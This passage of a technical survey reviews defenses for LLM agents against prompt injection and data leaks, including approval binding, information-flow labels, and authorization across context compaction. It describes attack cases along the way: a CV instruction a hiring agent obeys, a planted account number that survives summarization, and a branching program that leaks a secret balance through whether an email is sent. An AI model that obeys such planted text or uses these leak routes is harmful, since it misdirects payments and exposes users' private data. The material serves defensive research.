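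Li and colleagues compared PACE with other defenses on eight benchmarks and three models, reporting 79 columns of results, each for one model and one type of attack. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 columns and tied for lowest in 14. In the other three, the defense that beat it completed fewer ordinary tasks. On one set of web tasks, Fides let through 2.4% of attacks and PACE 4.8%, but Fides completed none of the ordinary tasks and PACE completed 92.9%. Across the full benchmarks, PACE lost at most three percentage points of utility compared with an undefended agent. On AgentDojo with GPT-5.6 Luna, PACE reduced the success rate of the most effective type of attack from 100% to 8.1%.

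In a further, adaptive test, an attacking model revised its text after each failure, with up to 50 attempts at each of 30 goals. It succeeded at 21 goals against an undefended agent and at none against PACE. The researchers had selected goals that required actions outside the user's request, which the second check is designed to block. In their audit of 629 AgentDojo pairings of a task and an attack, about 40% of the attacks didn't fail the authorization check, and the adaptive test didn't cover attacks of this kind.

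Li and colleagues also tested PACE with its parts switched on and off in 1,167 cases with a Qwen model. On the AgentDojo cases, the path check and the effect check each stopped every attack on their own, but the path check cut task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%, while the effect check cut it to 64.6%. Most of the measured security therefore came from comparing effects with the user's request, not from cutting paths. In the certified configuration, the path check's blocks would be final, so the stronger guarantee would probably come with much lower task completion. The loss in task completion was small on the full benchmarks, but on the AgentDyn cases in this test, completion fell from 66.7% to 33.3% with all the parts on.

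### Binding approval to the exact action

An approval is useful only if it covers what runs. Systems often record an approved file by its digest, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file's contents change. In the hidden-file example, the program that opens expected.txt produces different output depending on whether that file contains 4172 or 9999, but the program's digest is the same in both cases.

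A reviewer might approve a short file that starts a deployment, while the permissions that the deployment grants are in other files that it loads. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) measured how often such files change while the approved file stays the same. In the history of 20 public repositories, 542 commits (recorded sets of changes) altered a file that such a run reads, and 296 of them (54.6%) left the approved file unchanged. An approval covering every file the run reads would have needed renewal on about one commit in ten. Coding agents were unreliable at listing those files, choosing up to five different sets for the same task, so Hossen recommends taking the list from a source that software can verify.

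Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, binds approval to a single action instead of a file. Suppose an agent proposes a patch for a bug that a stranger reported. The system, CXI, handles the proposal as follows:

1. It converts the action to a standard form and checks where each security-relevant field came from. A build log may supply the path of a broken file, but it can't choose the tool or mark the change as approved.
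2. A validator approves the exact change to the repository, including the starting version and the contents of each file before and after.
3. CXI records the action and these approvals in a manifest and ties a single-use capability to the manifest's digest.
4. A ledger uses up the capability and issues a lease, without which the tool won't run.

If anything in the action changes after validation, the digest changes and the capability no longer matches. Nobody can use an approval for one repository to apply the same patch in another. A planted message can't cause the agent to repeat an approved action, because the capability works only once.

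In 400 coding runs, no unauthorized action got past CXI, and the agent completed 231 tasks. Of the rest, 73 runs produced output that the software couldn't parse, and 61 produced a change that wasn't authorized. In the other 35, the change was authorized and ran but didn't complete the task. CXI ensures that the approved change is the one that runs, but the validator still has to decide whether to approve it.

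Permission may also lapse while an action waits. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a test in which agents prepared code for release and the owner then withdrew permission. One service checked only whether the code or its destination had changed, and it published all 12 releases. Another rechecked the permission in the same operation as the release, and it published none.

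*Beyond Executable Models* (Wang, 2026) introduces Pufibara, which applies exact binding to submissions from agents that write models of physical systems, such as a heating circuit, in the Modelica language. Pufibara links every simulation result to the version of the model that produced it. If a simulation shows that pressure settles quickly enough and the agent then edits the model, the result stays in the record but doesn't count for the new version. Submission is a separate action that freezes the version the agent chose. An evaluator that the agent can't access scores that version and doesn't return the verdict for another attempt, which also prevents the verdict from leaking the grader's secret to the agent.

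Wang compared Pufibara with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 38 hard tasks, using the same underlying model for both and the same evaluator to score their frozen submissions. Claude Code submitted 21 models that ran but behaved incorrectly, and Pufibara submitted four. The gap can't be attributed to freezing or to linking results with versions, because the two systems differ in many other ways and each attempted every task only once. A pass means that the submission behaved correctly in the tested scenarios, so even an approval tied to the exact version tested doesn't establish that it will behave correctly in others.

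### When prior approval would be enough

A program that calls no model could be approved before it runs if a proof showed that, for every input it might receive, no information leaves it except what the policy allows. The approval would also have to cover every file and service the program depends on, and still be valid when the program runs. Input control would still have to keep secret data from any model that wrote the program or chose its inputs.

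Researchers could run an experiment to test how well reviewers judge instructions that a model interprets. They would write many pairs of skills like the two mail skills, with identical code and different instructions, and use scanners, models and sandbox tests to try to identify the leaking ones. An attacker would rewrite each leaking skill after every rejection. The approved skills would then run on realistic tasks with a monitor that recorded violations without blocking them. Each violation would be a case that prior approval had missed. The experiment would need fake secrets and a closed network, and researchers would have to repeat it for each new model, since the same instructions may be safe with one model and leak with another.

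PACE's adaptive test recorded no successful attacks in 30 trials, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11.4% at the 95% confidence level. By the same method, lowering that limit to 1% would take about 380 trials with no successful attacks, and the limit would apply only to skills and attacks like those tested.

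## Whether labels can follow data through a language model

A rule that requires trusted tool calls, or one that keeps confidential data from outsiders, works only if the label on the model's output correctly reflects the inputs that influenced it. But a language model keeps no record of which inputs it used, and any word in its context may influence any word it writes.

### A calendar entry blocked by a web page

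Suppose a user asks an assistant to look up a museum's Saturday opening hours and to add lunch with Ana to the calendar for noon on Friday. The policy lets only trusted requests change the calendar.

1. The model requests a web search. Its context contains only the user's message, so the request is trusted and the search runs.
2. The application adds a page from an unknown website to the context, which becomes untrusted.
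3. The model requests a calendar entry for lunch with Ana at noon on Friday. The page was in the context, so the request is untrusted and the policy blocks it.

Every detail of the entry came from the user. Attaching a restrictive label to an output that didn't use the restricted data is called over-tainting, or label creep. In this run, everything else the model writes in the session would also be labeled untrusted. But the application can't ignore the page, because a planted instruction in it could have moved the lunch or invited a stranger.

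Conservative propagation gives each output the join of all the input labels. It is sound, meaning it never drops a label that should have stayed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label propagation through models an open problem and says that systems can currently do no better. Flowsh still works this way. Kim and colleagues also give each file a single label, so one confidential line makes the whole file confidential. In the AgentDojo tests of Fides, strict policies roughly halved the number of tasks a basic planner completed.

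In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often conservative labels are unnecessary at 2,842 places where open-source programs insert data into a prompt and call a model. Between 12% and 14% of the inserted items had no visible effect on the output, so conservative labels would have been right for most items. These prompts are usually built from templates, but an agent may carry dozens of old tool results into each new request, so the share of unnecessary labels is probably higher for agents.

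### Writing the answer again without the page

One way to loosen a label is to find out whether the model needed the restricted data, and if not, to have it answer again without that data. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, start with an answer y that the model wrote from a prompt x and a full context C. They then remove every document whose label is more restrictive than some target, which leaves a smaller context C′. The smaller context is good enough if

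perplexity(y | x, C′) − perplexity(y | x, C) ≤ λ

Perplexity is 1 when the model is certain to produce the text and rises as the text becomes less likely. The designer chooses the tolerance λ. In the calendar example, the entry should be almost as likely without the web page, because the user's message contains all the details. The application discards the first version, has the model write the request again from the smaller context, and labels the new version trusted.

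The second writing step protects the label from mistakes in the test. If the test wrongly finds that the page was unnecessary, the new answer may be worse, but the model still wrote it without the page. The page can influence only which version the application uses, though an attacker could exploit this to force the stricter label or pass on a small amount of information.

Testing every subset of ten documents would require 1,024 comparisons. Siddiqui and colleagues instead test one context for each possible label, so if documents are labelled only trusted or untrusted, there is just one smaller context to try. The search finds all the loosest acceptable labels if adding documents never makes the answer less likely. Real models don't always meet this condition, so the search may keep a label that is stricter than necessary.

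On three datasets, the method found the exact label in at least 75% of cases and improved on the conservative label in at least 50%. In agent conversations, its label was looser than that of a baseline, which had the model predict the label itself, more than 85% of the time. The method can't help with the museum's opening hours, because the model needs the page to answer. It also requires extra model calls. Costa and colleagues say Fides could accommodate it, but they left it out for simplicity.

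### Measuring the strength of a flow

Geometric Information Flow, which *GIF* introduces, estimates how strongly each part of the context affects an output. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The method considers small random changes to the embeddings of one passage and calculates how much they would shift the probabilities of the next token. If U is the random change, τ its variance and Y the next token, then

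MI(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(I + τM) + o(τ)

MI is mutual information, which measures how much the token reveals about the change. I is the identity matrix. M combines how sensitive the model's internal state is to the passage with how sensitive the token probabilities are to that state. The last term shrinks faster than τ, so the bound holds only in the limit of small changes. The researchers checked the proof in Lean.

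Their main example is an agent that screens job applicants. The employer requires five years of experience, but an applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys it. The method assigns 82 bits of flow to the planted instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the context.

The researchers tested the method with six open-weight models. They ranked the tokens in each context by their estimated influence on the agent's actions, then checked whether the planted or private text ranked higher in runs that broke the policy. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen violation ranks above a randomly chosen clean run, so guessing would score 0.5. With the top 50 tokens, the method averaged 0.91 and 0.92 on two prompt-injection benchmarks but only 0.75 on a benchmark of privacy leaks. A method based on attention,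 the weights a model uses to combine information from different tokens, scored 0.84, 0.76 and 0.57 on the same benchmarks.

In that test, the scoring software already had a record of which text was planted or private. In a second test, a language model read the most influential passages and decided whether to allow each action. Given three passages, Qwen 3 8B matched GPT-5.5 on the two injection benchmarks at less than one eightieth of the cost. A very small model could also estimate flows for a model 200 times its size with almost no loss of accuracy. But an influential passage may be legitimate, so the final decision still depended on a model.

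An input can determine a model's output even when a small change to the input has almost no effect. Xu and colleagues give the example of a model that chooses between two tokens according to an input u. Token A has a score of 20u and token B has a score of 0. At u = 1, the model chooses A with near certainty, and the rate of change of A's log-probability with respect to u is only about 4 in 100 million. At u = −1, the model chooses B. The choice depends on u, but a test based on small changes reports almost no flow. The example doesn't contradict the theorem in *GIF*, because replacing one word with another isn't a small change.

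The problem matters because decisions such as "approve" or "reject" are often confident. For about one in five outputs of Qwen3-8B, the model gave all other tokens a combined probability of less than 1%. Removing an input and watching for a change has a different weakness. If the same fact appears twice, removing either copy changes nothing. Xu and colleagues tested both situations on four models, using the same kind of score as above but in percent, so 50 is chance:

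| Method | Fact repeated three times | Most confident fifth of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 99.0–100.0 | 90.9–96.0 |
| Removing one input | 54.0–68.8 | 84.2–88.9 |
| Geometric Information Flow | 62.6–73.7 | 62.5–75.3 |

Repetition is less of a problem for Siddiqui and colleagues' method, because it removes all documents with the same label together. If a trusted copy remains, the new answer can legitimately be based on it.

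### Choosing an error rate in advance

Sightline examines how strongly the model attends to each input while writing the output. A model can attend to text without using it, so Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on labeled examples to recognize which attention patterns indicate use.

They then set the classifier's threshold to limit the share of true flows it misses. Suppose they have 999 unrelated programs, draw one true flow from each and sort the flows by score. To miss at most 1%, they set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If a new program comes from the same population, a true flow drawn from it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000.

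In tests on unseen programs, Sightline missed about 1% of true flows and removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the unnecessary ones, depending on the model. In an agent with information-flow control, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got a forbidden call past the integrity policy.

The 1% limit is an average over programs like those in the calibration set, so it doesn't cover text that an attacker writes to fool the classifier. Errors may also be more common where they matter most. When Xu and colleagues set the overall miss rate to 5% for Qwen3-8B, Sightline missed 10.1% of true flows among the most confident outputs. Even at a 1% miss rate, if an agent makes 50 calls with one important flow in each and errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

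The reference labels also came from models. Three language models decided whether each output reflected each input, and another model had invented realistic values for most of the inputs. Xu and colleagues separately tested Sightline on outputs that contained a planted value word for word. It found all 476 of these flows, but copying is the easiest kind of flow to detect.

### Following influence through memory

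An agent may store a web page's contents on Monday and use them on Thursday, when the page is no longer in its context. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system for reconstructing such flows from a record of the agent's work. NeuroTaint keeps a graph of what the agent read, stored and retrieved. For each sensitive tool call, it finds the earlier sources connected to the call and compares their text with the call's arguments. It looks for shared wording, similar meaning and a unique marker added to the source, and it compares long documents piece by piece.

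If the texts don't match, the source may still have influenced which tool the agent called. NeuroTaint then has a model compare two versions of the history, one with neutral text in place of the source, and predict whether the agent would have made the same call without the source. NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent to test this prediction. It replaces only one source at a time, so if two pages each contain the same instruction, the model may correctly predict that removing either one alone wouldn't change the call, and NeuroTaint would miss the influence of both.

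Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios, half of which contain a flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive call. It found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. In ten of the 13 misses, the text no longer resembled the source after being rewritten or stored. In the other three, the source had influenced the choice of call. Most false alarms involved outputs on the same topic as the source, or facts that the model could have produced without it.

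The comparison with Fides, which had 92 misses and 106 false alarms, provides little evidence about conservative labels, because Cai and colleagues used Fides to detect known paths between tools. It flagged nothing on four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the misses. The basic labeling rule of Costa and colleagues would have marked every call made with an untrusted source in the context as untrusted, including calls where the source changed only the choice of tool.

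TaintBench's labels record the flows each scenario was meant to contain, but a model may not follow the scenario. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, NeuroTaint's detection rate fell from 93.5% to 54.7%, probably in part because the stronger model refused some attacks. NeuroTaint works after the run, so it can help an investigator trace a leak but can't prevent one.

### A leak through the choice of action

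Researchers also disagree about how strong a guarantee agents need. Suppose a planted instruction leads an agent to write this program, where the balance is secret:

```
if balance > 10000: send_email("m@example.com", "hello")
else: do_nothing()
```

The email doesn't contain the balance, but its arrival reveals that the balance is above 10,000. Explicit secrecy accepts the program, because replaying the step "send hello" with a different balance gives the same email. GAAP, *SPA* and CaMeL would block it, because they add the condition's label to the step. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe a leak that CaMeL misses. It works like this:

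```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email("m@example.com", "hello")
```

CaMeL makes a variable's label stricter only when an assignment to it runs. If the balance is above 10,000, `tmp` becomes false and confidential. The program then skips `rich = False`, so `rich` stays true and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, `tmp` stays true and public, `rich` becomes false, and no email goes out. Whether the email goes out reveals the same secret as before, although the variable that controls it is labeled public in both cases.

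Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus to rule out such gaps. A conditional in this language returns a value instead of changing a variable, and the value carries the condition's label whichever branch runs. A conversation with a model carries the join of the labels on every message sent to it, because the model may have used all of them. The calculus's probabilistic noninterference theorem therefore doesn't depend on knowing which inputs the model used.

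A developer can avoid over-tainting by splitting the work between conversations. For the calendar task, the program can fork the conversation, read the museum's page in the copy and discard the copy. The original conversation stays trusted, so the policy allows the lunch entry. The opening hours remain untrusted, and adding them to the calendar under the same policy would require an explicit endorsement. Endorsing them relaxes only their integrity label and does not weaken the guarantee for secrets.

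Garby and colleagues object that Fides's exceptions are hard to audit, since nobody can tell from a run whether a permitted yes/no value was harmless or leaked information. Costa and colleagues accept some leaks through an agent's choices to keep agents useful. A single choice may reveal little, but the leak becomes serious when repeated. CaMeL, for example, reruns failed programs, and Garby and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the pattern of failures to extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

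The stricter rules still allowed useful work on AgentDojo's banking tasks. An agent written in the calculus completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off. Turning the checks on halved CaMeL's completion rate. Attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs that included one. A theorem about forbidden flows doesn't rule out harm from flows the policy permits. Banking tasks alone also don't show how much work would fail where agents must mix more data.

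### A summary that looks like the user's own words

Long conversations lose provenance through compaction, a process that has little to do with the model's internals. When a conversation nears the context limit, the agent's software has a model summarize the earlier turns and continues from the summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In all of them, the software inserted the summary as a user message.

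Some defenses derive an agent's permissions from the user's messages. After compaction, such a defense may mistake text from a web page for something the user said. In terms of labels, the software has endorsed the page's text without anyone deciding to do so.

Fei and colleagues tested this with Progent, a defense that turns a request into a list of permitted tool calls. They had it derive a new list for each request, because the agent completed 68% of later tasks that way but only 12% with a list fixed at the start. In one test, the user had said which account to use for the rent, but a planted notice gave a different account as plain information. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The new list allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote it and 59% when another did. Lists derived from the user's own words never allowed that payment.

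Better summaries would not solve the problem. The strongest models usually marked planted instructions as suspicious but rarely marked planted data, because a false account number looks like a real one. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that sees only the text and not who wrote it:

p(accept genuine) − p(accept forged) ≤ D

D is the total variation distance, the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a genuine record falls in the set and the probability that a forged one does. If D is 0.05 and the system accepts 95% of genuine records, it must accept at least 90% of forged ones. If the forgeries are indistinguishable from genuine records, D is zero and the system accepts both equally often.

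One remedy attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and copies the message unchanged through compaction. A gate checks that the messages are authentic, complete and in order before it passes them to the component that writes permissions. If any check fails, the agent gets no permissions. The agent itself still reads the summary that compaction produces.

With the gate, no attack succeeded in 40 AgentDojo runs. An attacker may still stop the agent from working by causing a check to fail. The gate also can't help when the user lets a document supply a value, as in "pay the account on the invoice", unless the application can authenticate the document's source.

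### Paraphrase and disclosure by omission

A model can also disclose a record without copying any of its words. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that disguise a request for private information as ordinary work. In one, an outsider invites the agent to fill in its section of a shared document, and the agent writes a description of someone's health. In another, the outsider mixes true and false records on a page, asks the agent to clean it up, and learns which records are true because the agent refuses to delete them.

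Their defense, FlowSeal, labels sensitive records by owner and tracks the data in ordinary software outside the model. Whenever the agent tries to write or share something, an interceptor checks the destination and the labels. If necessary, it has a separate model compare the outgoing text with the protected records. This model doesn't receive the conversation, so the outsider's story can't lead it to treat the disclosure as legitimate.

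FlowSeal reduced leaks in the shared-document attack from 52.2% to 0.5% of sensitive items. Across all eight attacks, it leaked between 0% and 3.3%. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best baseline. In a test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the attack based on refused deletions revealed 34.7% of items under an earlier defense and none under FlowSeal.

Rules outside the model determine when a check happens, but the check still relies on a model to detect whether a paraphrase reveals a record. The model can miss a subtle hint or block a harmless sentence about the same subject. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model, so their results don't show how well the check works on text designed to manipulate the model.

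### A test for inferred labels

To decide whether inferred labels can replace conservative ones, researchers would need to know which inputs changed an agent's actions. They could find out by applying the definition of noninterference directly. For each task, they would replace a piece of labeled data, including all its copies, with several alternatives and run the agent many times with each. If the probabilities of its tool calls changed, the data influenced the agent, and an inferred label that left it out would be wrong.

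Testing only one replacement value can miss true flows. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, 84 true flows didn't show up with the first replacement value but did with another. Sightline detected 79.8% of these, well below its performance on ordinary cases.

The test would also need an attacker who knows how the labels are inferred and rewrites a text until it changes the agent's action without leaving a label. The test should count errors per completed task, because one missed flow can make every later label wrong. By the method used for PACE's adaptive test, about 380 attacks without a miss would put an upper bound of 1% on the error rate, and about 3,800 would put it at 0.1%. The 0.1% bound might be necessary for payments but not for calendar entries.

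The test should measure how many more legitimate tasks inferred labels allow than conservative labels do in a system that already hides data in variables or separate conversations. Comparing inferred labels with a basic planner would exaggerate the gain. The test should also include the method of Siddiqui and colleagues, because an error about influence in that method can make the answer worse without making its label wrong.
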